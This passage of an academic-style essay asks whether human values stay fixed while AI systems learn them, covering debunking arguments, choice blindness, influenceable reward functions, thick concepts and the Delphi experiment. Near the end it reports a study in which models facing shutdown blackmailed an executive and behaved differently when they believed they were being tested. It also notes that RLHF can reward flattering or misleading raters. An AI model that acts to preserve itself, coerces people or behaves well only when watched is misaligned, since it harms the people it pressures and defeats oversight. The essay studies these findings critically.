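A fully informed person would know how evolution had shaped her values, and that knowledge could change them. Dale and Saad compare it to discovering that a pill made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might happen to be true, but you would no longer have any reason to hold it. According to debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it had no tendency to favour moral truth.

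Some of these arguments apply only to particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals, while others apply to all moral values. Dale and Saad stress that the soundness of these arguments is extremely controversial, and they think the ones that apply to all moral values are the least plausible. If an argument would require people to give up nearly everything they believe about morality, it may be more reasonable to reject one of its premises.

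Dale and Saad show that debunking arguments can threaten moral beliefs even if moral realism is false and values depend on people's attitudes rather than on an independent truth. Suppose a person thinks the right values are those she would keep after reflecting with full information, and she believes that wasting food is always wrong. If learning the evolutionary history of that belief would lead her to drop it, the history is evidence against the belief on her own theory. How much she would drop depends on which arguments persuaded her, and here too their order could matter. Dale and Saad warn that an AI system might keep acceptable values after any one debunking argument but lose them after a sequence of them.

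Dale and Saad conclude that designers should prefer a system that responds too little to such arguments over one that responds too much. Responding wrongly could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while responding correctly would not make an otherwise dangerous system safe. For example, a system might rightly distrust prejudice against outsiders because that prejudice grew out of tribalism, and then discard the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. A cautious system may keep a prejudice it should have lost, so they want people to be able to correct the system later.

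Dale and Saad themselves propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. As a test, they suggest inventing evidence of a disreputable evolutionary origin for people's belief that early death is bad, then asking the parliament whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. An argument that persuaded one member would probably not persuade another, so the parliament would do nothing. Dale and Saad admit that this approach is much less attractive where doing nothing is also dangerous, as it is on a motorway. Doing nothing would also be dangerous in a hospice if a patient were in pain and the members could not agree on what to give him.

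## Do values hold still while a system learns them?

Designers could avoid the difficulties of idealisation by aiming only at what people value now. The hospice's system would ask the dying man whether he wants to know how long he has left, record his answer and act on it. That is safe if he had a preference before the system asked and the question didn't change it.

### Preferences made in the asking

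In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A system that learned from their choices would rank the bets in the opposite order from one that learned from their prices. Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys this research and adds that choosing can itself change a preference. People tend to rate an option higher once they have chosen it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. The dying man only half wants the number, so choosing may change his preference too.

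Moral opinions might be more settled than opinions about bets. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* with 160 people in a park. Each person rated 12 moral statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Some rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The participants then turned back to the first page, read some of their answers aloud and explained them. By then, a strip of paper with the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

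Participants corrected slightly fewer than half of the altered answers, even counting those who only said afterwards that something had felt wrong. About 69% accepted at least one of their two reversals. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and they unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. People who felt strongly about a statement noticed more often, but they missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their answer had been at the very end of the scale.

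This doesn't show that the participants' values changed. They had good reason to trust a form they had filled in minutes earlier, and most people can find something to say for either side of a hard issue. Hall and colleagues revealed the trick at the end, so they couldn't see whether the new opinions would have lasted. They also hesitate to call such attitudes unreal, because that would mean half the Swedish population has no real view on the most prominent current moral issues.

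*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated this effect, known as choice blindness, in several domains. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered voters' answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign, and the voters detected no more than 22% of the changes. The Swedish study found a change in voting intentions, but an Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), did not. The Argentine participants were also less confident about answers that had been altered without their noticing, which suggests that some trace of the original opinion survived. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) found that false feedback made people see themselves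 as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily".

An assistant with a long memory could have a similar effect without any trick. Suppose the hospice's system misreads the man's silence and later tells him that he preferred not to know. He might accept this and find reasons for it, and the next log entry would then seem to confirm the misreading.

### Slower changes

Societies change their values over decades. The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel argues that designers should expect such changes during the lifetime of what they build. A new value may emerge, or people may rank or understand an old one differently. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* gives the example of environmental sustainability, which an AI system may have to rank higher as laws and social norms change. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart traced much of this change to the conditions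 in which each generation grows up. People who grow up with scarcity tend to favour security and conformity, while those who grow up in stable conditions give more weight to autonomy and self-expression.

Some values change more slowly than others. Kanwal and Tran distinguish between passing wants, practical goals, the commitments that make up someone's identity, and abstract values such as benevolence and security. They report that abstract values persist for a long time and that people in many cultures organise them in similar ways. The night nurse may therefore value kindness throughout her career and still change her mind several times about what it requires at a bedside. If only "kindness" stays fixed, the target is stable but too general for a machine to work out from it what to say to the man.

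AI systems can affect some of these changes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues. In work by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more often persuasive than human debaters when given basic demographic information about the other person. Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is good evidence of lasting influence on beliefs about what happened, but showing that a system has changed what people care about most deeply would require following their conduct for much longer.

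### Which self should the system serve?

The usual mathematical model of value learning gives a person one reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it vary:

R_θ(s, a, s′)

This is the score that a person in state θ gives to an action a that turns situation s into s′. The state θ includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as values, beliefs and moods, and the AI system's actions can change it. Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach.

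Suppose the hospice's system can leave a patient alone or nudge him. Nudging him would change his values, and leaving him alone would not. By his present values, leaving him alone scores 6 a day and nudging him scores 3. By the values he would come to hold after the nudge, leaving him alone scores 4 and nudging him scores 10. Leaving him alone is therefore better by his present values, but nudging him is better by his later ones. More data about the patient wouldn't help the system choose, because it already knows all four numbers.

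Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria a designer might use. The table shows how they apply to this patient, assuming his values change after the first day of nudging.

| Criterion | Values that set the score | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he holds on each day | Nudge, if at least two days count |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Nudge |
| Initial reward | Those he starts with | Leave alone |
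| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he holds on each day, if the system leaves their course unchanged | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Those he holds now, counting only the next step | Leave alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set he could reach, none of which may prefer inaction | Leave alone |

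The nudge earns more real-time reward because 3 + 10 is more than 6 + 6. Carroll and colleagues generalise this to simple cases with two possible sets of values and no way back to the first. They prove that a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will replace the first set with the second if the second allows a higher average score than the first ever could.

Under most of the criteria, a system would leave this patient alone, but each criterion is unsafe in some cases. A therapy chatbot that served a user's initial values could reinforce unhealthy habits of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question. It could even push someone away from the values it serves. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it, and a system that served this ambition would steer him into it. A myopic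 system may offer clickbait, which gets the next click but gradually erodes the user's trust. Unambiguous desirability protects every version of the person, but often permits only inaction. It also needs a definition of inaction, and once patients rely on a system, its silence affects them too.

Current methods resemble some of these criteria. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems to real-time reward because these systems count clicks as they happen. They compare standard RLHF to final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering or misleading them. These comparisons are loose and depend on simplifying assumptions, but they show how a method can reward influence without anyone planning it.

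The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes averaging across a person's past, present and future selves, which would respect both of the patient's outlooks. With equal weights for the present and later selves, leaving him alone averages 5 and the nudge averages 6.5. The options tie when the present self has two thirds of the weight, so the designers must still decide how much each self counts. They must also assume that a 10 from one self means the same as a 10 from the other.

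Two stories fit the patient's numbers. In one, he wants honest answers about his illness, and the system steers him off the subject until he prefers small talk, which it can easily supply. In the other, he refuses to see his estranged son, and the system keeps raising the matter until he agrees and comes to treasure the visits. Many people would object to the system's influence in the first story but welcome it in the second. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that changing the story behind an example while keeping the mathematics the same can reverse people's intuitions about it, so the mathematics may not be enough to identify the right criterion.

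### When a specification stops changing

In the April 2026 version of *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri argues that any fixed statement of values will fail as AI systems become more capable and independent. He combines Hume's gap between what people do and what they ought to do with Berlin's claim that some values have no common measure. He adds what he calls the extended frame problem, which is that a powerful system changes the world its designers wrote the values for.

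His example is consent. Designers train an assistant to get users' explicit approval before it acts. Over time it builds rapport with them, because trusting users are easier to assist, and they begin to approve things they would once have refused. People now need to distinguish free consent from consent the relationship produced, but the training data recorded only approval.

Each difficulty has a partial remedy, but Spizzirri claims that the remedies undermine one another. Richer data about people's choices might narrow Hume's gap, but he objects that if values are plural, the data will contain conflicts that nobody can resolve. Those conflicts are still evidence about what people value. If a nurse can't rank two jobs, for example, a set of utility functions can represent her incomplete ranking. Richer data may therefore still help, although they don't show how to act where her ranking is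 incomplete.

Designers can respond to pluralism by keeping several objectives instead of one score. Spizzirri replies that the system's own operation will change what those objectives mean. That may be true, but a single objective would go out of date in the same way, so this is a separate problem that keeping several objectives doesn't cause.

His most persuasive pairing concerns continual data collection, where he says new data will still be expressed in the old vocabulary. That is true if raters can only pick the better of two answers. But if a nurse can write that a patient agreed only because he had grown attached to the system, her comment introduces a new distinction. The system then needs a way to use a distinction its designers never provided. Demski wanted much the same from a learner that accepts corrections at every level.

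Spizzirri also argues that a system with several objectives must eventually choose one action, and so must weigh them covertly, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. The nurse faces the same choice whenever kindness and candour conflict. Spizzirri accepts that the kind of system he prefers would face it too, though that system could revise its answer. The three difficulties are real and cumulative, but they interlock less than he claims. Most of his case against fixed specifications rests on the extended frame problem, where he claims only that the known remedies fail and allows that someone might find a better one.

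He thinks the trouble begins with "closure", when a specification stops changing in response to what it governs. A system can be closed in its parameters, its objective, its human oversight or its concepts, but he thinks the trap needs only a fixed objective and fixed concepts, so retraining every month just replaces one snapshot with a newer one. He cites experiments in which leading models behaved worse with tools and more independence than in ordinary tests as evidence that the danger is already present. But those experiments suggest that training carries over badly to new settings, which would be dangerous even if human values never changed.

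### Following a moving target

Many researchers already expect to keep updating. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and defined value alignment as an ongoing process. A defender of the fixed target can agree and hold only the updating rule fixed. Tomašev and colleagues use a rule of this kind:

new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

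A system can follow a change in a user's values without changing its learning rule. V stands for the user's values, M for the system's model of them, and λ for how fast the model learns. Suppose V is a nurse's view of candour, which moves from 0 to 1 and stays there. If M starts at 0 and λ is 0.2, M covers a fifth of the remaining distance at each step and reaches about 0.89 after ten steps.

Tomašev and colleagues also let the system influence the user:

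new V = V + α(M − V)

Here α measures how strongly the system draws her back towards its picture of her. Suppose α is 0.1 and nothing else affects her. As the model moves up from 0, she moves down from 1, and they meet at

λ / (λ + α) = 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67

The system ends up modelling the nurse perfectly, but a third of her change of mind has disappeared. If the system learns half as fast and influences her twice as strongly, two thirds of it disappears. In both cases, the model would get a perfect score on a test that checked only whether it matched her.

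The full model adds friends, experience and random exploration. Its simulations suggest that an influence of constant strength can lock people into outdated values, and that a more adaptive system would reduce the risk. "Trust traps" can also form in them, where people keep using an assistant because it agrees with them, while both drift away from their surroundings. But the model assumes a best set of values for each social environment and measures success by how close people's values come to it. Tomašev and colleagues say they intend no ethical claim by this. The disclaimer is necessary because the model would count a blunt nurse as the best adapted at the blunt hospice, whether or not nurses there ought to be blunt.

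Defenders of a fixed target can also argue, as "Morality as Fixed Computation" does, that people's opinions change while the question they are trying to answer stays the same. Perhaps people always wanted to know whether someone had freely agreed, and explicit approval was only a test that later stopped working. Someone who comes to value sustainability may have cared about her grandchildren all along and learned something new about the climate. In Carroll and colleagues' model, both would count as changes in the reward function, because θ includes beliefs. This reply explains many apparent changes of value but is less convincing for MacIntyre's portrait painters, who seem to have taken up a new aim when they began to paint likenesses.

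Spizzirri would object that a fixed updating rule is still a fixed objective. But his own alternative also requires a system to remain responsive to people's continuing moral practice. That requirement is a fixed target at a higher level unless people may revise it, in which case they need some way to tell whether a revision is an improvement.

### Learning or manipulation?

The patient's approval afterwards doesn't show whether he learned or was manipulated, because he is content in both cases. His approval beforehand doesn't settle it either, since he would have refused his son's visits. Dewey would judge the new values by the consequences of living by them, but a patient who has stopped wanting honest answers may never notice what he has lost.

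The people in the park were given no new reason to change their minds, only a false record of their own answers. By contrast, Costello and colleagues report that an exchange of arguments changed people's minds about conspiracies. We can tell these two kinds of influence apart without deciding who was right about surveillance. That suggests judging influence by its process, which should be truthful and open and leave the person able to resist it.

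Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences develop over time instead of satisfying whatever preferences people have. They want changes in preferences to be coherent, grounded in knowledge and endorsed on reflection, and to leave people better able to handle uncertainty. They also want designers to set bounds against manipulation, which assumes designers can already recognise it. The other conditions don't exclude every bad change, because a person can become cruel in a coherent way and endorse the change on reflection.

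Spizzirri requires an open system to resist manipulation and develop in a genuinely moral direction, but he lists how to tell healthy development from drift or manipulation as a question he can't answer. He compares such a system to a child, whose development psychologists can observe and correct. Psychologists can do this, but they rely on some idea of what a decent adult is like.

A moral realist can define learning as a change that brings someone closer to the moral truth, and Firth could define it as a change towards what an ideal observer would approve of. These definitions are clear, but a hospice can't measure either kind of change, so in practice its staff would judge the process instead. Neither side can tell learning from manipulation using only a record of what people valued before and after.

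Judging the process also requires a value judgement. Suppose the system never lies to the man about his son, explains why it raises the subject and would stop if he asked. But every evening it mentions a happy memory, and never the reasons he broke off contact. Whether it is helping him reconsider or wearing him down depends on which of his reasons deserved consideration.

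## Can a learner outside a practice grasp its values?

Judging whether the hospice's system is helping a man reconsider or wearing him down requires a sense of what counts as pressure, which people normally get from dealing with one another. A language model has read a great deal about pressure but has never been a patient or a nurse. The last assumption behind treating values as a fixed target is that such an outsider can still learn what the nurse knows.

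### What an outsider might miss

The best-known reason to doubt that a learner outside a practice can grasp its values comes from McDowell's essay "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). McDowell himself used it to argue against the view, held by R. M. Hare among others, that the meaning of a word such as "kind" can be separated into a plain description and an expression of approval.

McDowell asks readers to imagine an outsider watching a close-knit community that has its own word for some virtue. The outsider doesn't share the members' admiration for the acts they call by this name, and doesn't even try to make sense of it. McDowell doubts that this person could always predict whether the members would apply the word to a new act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets the argument out in steps, which for "cruel" run roughly as follows:

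1. If "cruel" divides into a neutral description that fits all and only cruel acts, plus a negative evaluation, then someone could learn which acts are cruel without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody could learn this without understanding the evaluation.
3. So "cruel" doesn't divide in this way.

Philosophers often defend the second step with shapelessness, the thesis that the things an evaluative word applies to have no real similarity that anyone could state in neutral terms. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Margaret Little's examples of cruelty: kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. But a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't cruel. Simon Kirchin adds that a verdict can keep changing as details accumulate. It might be cruel to refuse a small child chocolate, kind to refuse it for the sake of her teeth, and kinder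 to give it to her if someone has just hurt her feelings.

McDowell accepts that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, but he denies that this gives an outsider a pattern to follow. Suppose 20 neutral yes-or-no facts describe every bedside conversation. Someone could in principle list all of the roughly one million possible conversations and mark which are unkind. An outsider who had seen a thousand entries would still need a reason to expect one verdict rather than the other on the next. A pattern in the neutral facts would provide that reason, but the unkind conversations may have nothing in common except that they are unkind.

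This goes further than McDowell's claim that nobody can codify what a kind person knows. That claim left open whether a learner could pick up the concept from examples. If he is right about the outsider, examples aren't enough for someone who ignores the concern behind the word.

### Following a word without sharing its values

Bernard Williams thought that an observer who did try to understand the concern could succeed. An anthropologist doesn't have to accept a village's sexual morality to know what the villagers will call lewd. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg, 2007) quotes Williams as saying that an insightful observer can anticipate how people use a concept without sharing their values, but "also has to grasp imaginatively its evaluative point". McDowell needn't disagree, because his outsider fails by not trying to understand, and he says that not sharing the admiration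 needn't be an obstacle.

Hare thought that even an unsympathetic outsider could grasp a practice's values. He argued that a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness can notice which qualities other people call kind, meet someone with very similar qualities and predict that people will call them kind too. Blomberg points out that Hare assumes the qualities are purely descriptive, which is the point in dispute. But he also questions Williams's position, because if grasping a concept's point means more than having a neutral description, it is unclear how grasping it differs from accepting it.

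Someone outside a practice may be able to grasp its values by imagining the feelings behind them. A woman who has left her mother's church may know at once what her mother would call sinful, even without a neutral definition of sin. She can imagine the reverence and shame behind the word, though she no longer thinks those feelings are justified. But she relies on her own feelings to imagine them, so her case doesn't show that a machine could do the same.

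Simon Blackburn agrees with McDowell that an outsider might never master "funny", since funny things may have nothing else in common. But he thinks words such as "cruel" and "courageous" follow describable patterns, because otherwise they would be hard to teach. Blomberg finds McDowell's argument "remarkably weak" against non-cognitivism, while Croom defends the argument in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. Value learning depends less on whether the argument refutes non-cognitivism than on whether its second step is true.

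Väyrynen gives a good reason to think that "cruel" isn't special in being hard to define in other words. Nobody can say what all painful things have in common without using the idea of pain, and philosophers have notoriously struggled to define even "horse" or "red". Biologists use the same term for a bodily structure even when different genes or cells produce it. If "cruel" is hard to define for the same general reason, the difficulty has nothing to do with value. McDowell might welcome this conclusion, since he thinks that even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of how to go on. But then his argument gives no special reason to think that a machine that has learned to recognise horses would fail to recognise cruelty.

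A learner also doesn't need a definition. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes that spelling out a thick concept for a computer assumes that its descriptive and evaluative parts can be separated. A system trained on examples skips this step. Jonathan Dancy, who denies that morality depends on general principles, argued in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that people can acquire moral concepts from instances that lack the similarity a general rule would require. According to Blomberg, Dancy appealed to neural networks to show that a learner could master even a shapeless concept. If so, a machine's success in learning a concept doesn't refute the claim that the concept is shapeless.

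### Delphi

In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online and invited the public to ask it for moral verdicts. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of ignoring a phone call from one's boss. Delphi labelled this bad, and still bad on a workday, but justifiable during a meeting. Its developers said it had trouble with illegal acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

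Visitors soon found worse failures. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that people easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from Delphi, and that the website added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also rated it reasonable for parents to spend $15 on their children's Christmas presents, okay to spend $15,000 or even $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. The order is sensible, but the threshold for waste is absurdly high. Setting a better one would have required some understanding of what else people could do with $15 million.

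*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study of Delphi, a language model trained on common-sense questions and then on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. On situations held back from training, Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples and 60.2% for GPT-3.

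The comparison favours Delphi because it had trained on the same kind of data. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included examples, so part of its original deficit may have come from a prompt that didn't show what sort of answer the researchers wanted. Delphi reached 86.9% with only a thousandth of the training examples, which suggests that the underlying model had already learned much of what it needed from ordinary text.

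These figures measure prediction on familiar kinds of cases. To test new cases, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple acts. Delphi judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was okay, and that killing one to please a child was wrong. When an added detail changed people's verdicts, Delphi's verdicts always changed in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases they also changed by the same amount. Kirchin's chocolate example depends on changes of this kind, so the result is evidence that a machine can follow at least some of them.

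However, the researchers had already done part of the work for Delphi, because someone who writes "to please a child" has picked out the detail that matters. The nurse has to notice for herself that the man is frightened, among hundreds of other things she could notice. A system that judges descriptions well may still fail at this earlier step of noticing what matters, which McDowell considers the heart of moral knowledge.

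Delphi also learned its judges' limitations. It correctly classified kissing someone on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and rude in Vietnam, but it classified eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues combined 213 social groups with 38 human rights and asked whether each group had each right. Delphi got 1.3% of these questions wrong overall, but about 6% for groups defined by social and economic status, such as poor and homeless people. When they asked instead whether people should have the right, the overall error fell to 0.2%.

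That drop suggests that Delphi had learned both how people treat the homeless and how people think the homeless should be treated. To count the original answers as errors, the researchers had to adopt a moral position, which they took from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Väyrynen draws a related distinction between what a word correctly applies to and what its users believe it applies to. Delphi's agreement with the crowdworkers is evidence only that it learned what people believe the word applies to.

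None of this directly tests McDowell's argument, because Delphi was not an outsider in his sense. It learned from text full of people calling things cruel, explaining why, apologising and forgiving each other. A fairer test would give a learner neutral descriptions of acts, label some of them with an invented word, and withhold all other evaluative language. If the learner then applied the word to new acts as the community did, that would be strong evidence against the second step of the argument. The test would be hard to set up, since even "she interrupted him" carries a hint of criticism.

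### Judging the reasons

A system might give the right verdict for the wrong reason. Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. About 900 Americans rated the advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

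The study tests the reasons a model gives, but only by how they strike readers who don't have to live with the consequences. Clear and considerate prose might account for a small advantage. MacIntyre would want people with long experience of the kind of problem to judge the advice, such as hospice nurses for advice about a prognosis. It would also help to know how the people who asked for the advice fared when they followed it.

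Models can also talk fluently about ethical concepts. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked each model to rank ethical considerations and to arrange 15 ethical terms along three dimensions. Some models separated inner character from justice towards others, and some separated what is permitted from what is required. Most said their rankings could change with context. These answers show how the models describe their ethics, which may differ from how they act, just as a person can explain honesty well and still lie.

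*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a more basic problem. Researchers often give a model survey questions and report which culture's values its answers resemble. Doing so assumes that the answers would be much the same if the questions were in another format, that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make the model answer like a member of that culture. All three assumptions failed in the paper's experiments with leading models, and prompting for a particular culture had erratic effects.

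Their results concern whether a model's answers are stable, which researchers need to establish before asking whether the answers are right. People's answers also change with wording, as the studies of surgery and choice blindness found. But a nurse whose idea of kindness changed with the layout of a form would have little grasp of kindness. The results count against single survey scores more than against Delphi's figures, because Delphi predicted verdicts on thousands of concrete situations.

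*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) describes how researchers could test for more than imitation, by looking for evidence that a model gives appropriate answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. One test case is a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A thoughtful adviser might worry about the family's relationships, but a model that objected that this was incest would be responding to a superficial resemblance. The training text is unlikely to contain a stock answer to such cases, so they test both whether a model can handle new situations and whether it responds to the relevant reasons. However, a model could do well on them and still behave badly when it has something to gain.

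### A pattern in the language

One explanation of these successes is that language contains a learnable pattern of values. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, points out that people have always had to pass on their values to their children, who are intelligent beings they could not fully control, and that they do it largely by talking. A child learns far more about other people's beliefs and desires from language than from gestures or glances, and language lets each generation build on what earlier ones worked out. A model trained on enough of this talk might learn what Williams's observer learns in the village.

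Delphi's performance on the 259 new situations supports this explanation, as does its rapid progress from few examples. The explanation would be weaker if models kept failing on new kinds of case where experienced people agreed, even after the researchers had described every relevant detail. It would also be weaker if the instability that Khan and colleagues found in surveys also appeared in ordinary moral judgements. The children LaCroix describes don't settle the question, because they live with the people who talk to them.

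A practice-based account can accept that models learn a great deal from text, because the text records what people learned by nursing, teaching and raising children. A model that learns from it depends on those people, much as a reader of medical journals depends on doctors. If people stopped doing this work, the record would stop growing, however well the model had learned it.

Changes in whether doctors tell patients they have cancer show why this could matter. In 1961 Donald Oken reported that 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital generally preferred not to tell them. In 1979 Dennis Novack and colleagues put similar questions to doctors at another American hospital, and 97% preferred to tell them. A model trained on medical opinion from 1961 could have predicted doctors' views at the time very accurately, and it would have advised hiding the diagnosis. By 1979 treatments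 had improved, and patients and doctors had argued about what respect for patients required. To keep up, the model would have needed either new text from them or a way to reach the same conclusion by itself.

Researchers could test whether an outside learner can grasp a practice's values. They could train a model only on text from before such a change, tell it in neutral terms what happened next, such as which treatments doctors developed and how patients fared, and ask it how the standards of good care should change. If the model repeatedly anticipated revisions that practitioners later came to accept, it would be hard to argue that it merely recorded their work. Failure would support the practice-based account, but only if people given the same information did better.

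Participants matter less when a practice has ended. A model could learn from the letters and novels of respectable Victorians to call things lewd just as they did, without needing correction from anyone living. Williams thought that people who step back from a traditional way of life and question it may lose its concepts. If so, the model might keep using the word in a way that hardly anyone still has a reason to.

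Models may also affect practices that people still take part in. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a manager who asks a model which job applicant is the most qualified. "Qualified" might mean productive or good for the team, and people can reasonably disagree about which matters more. The model picks one interpretation and presents it as what the word means, so the manager may never notice there was a choice. If every hospice asked the same system what "kind" requires, nurses would have fewer of the disagreements that might improve the standard.

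### Applying a concept without caring

Even a system that always recognised unkindness might not mind being unkind. Hare's hard-bitten person is like this, and so is a fraudster who studies what people find considerate in order to win their trust. Lu distinguishes moral conformity (acting in accordance with norms) from having a morality of one's own. To have its own, a system must work out principles for itself, intend to act on them and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. Lu compares the chess computer Deep Blue, which observers explained by its brute-force search and the rules its programmers gave it, with AlphaGo, whose strategies taught professional Go players something new.

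Lu says current language models can't reason morally because they produce moral sentences by predicting words and can't derive the principles they ought to follow. Lu doesn't test this claim. The point about predicting words is also weak by Lu's own standard, which is about what a system can do, not how it does it. The standard also doesn't require feelings, so a system could meet it without caring about anyone the way a good nurse does.

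*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an Anthropic study of 16 models, provides some of the clearest evidence about conduct. In one simulation, a model managing a company's e-mail learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Models often wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then attempted it anyway.

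These models could apply the concept but were not guided by it. The scenario was artificial and left them few alternatives, and developers have since replaced the models, so the 96% is weak evidence about current ones. In one variant, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested. It blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and about 7% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well in an evaluation will behave the same way elsewhere.

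If a system kept acting kindly when doing so put it at a disadvantage, when it had no reason to think anyone was watching, and when its training had rewarded something else, that would be evidence against the view that it only applies the word. A hospice would get most of what it needs from such conduct, whether or not the system felt anything. An enactivist such as Cannon would still say that nothing can matter to a system with no life of its own to maintain, and no test of conduct could disprove that claim.

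McDowell, who thinks that a failure to act shows clouded perception, would say that the blackmailing model's grasp of the wrong was incomplete. Williams's observer can understand a concept perfectly well and remain unmoved. The two views lead to different predictions if an incomplete grasp affects judgement as well as conduct. On McDowell's view, a system that didn't care should then misjudge some new cases that good nurses get right, and researchers could find out whether it does by testing it on enough difficult cases. If it judged every case as well as the nurses did, McDowell could still say that it failed to see something, but he would have to explain what.
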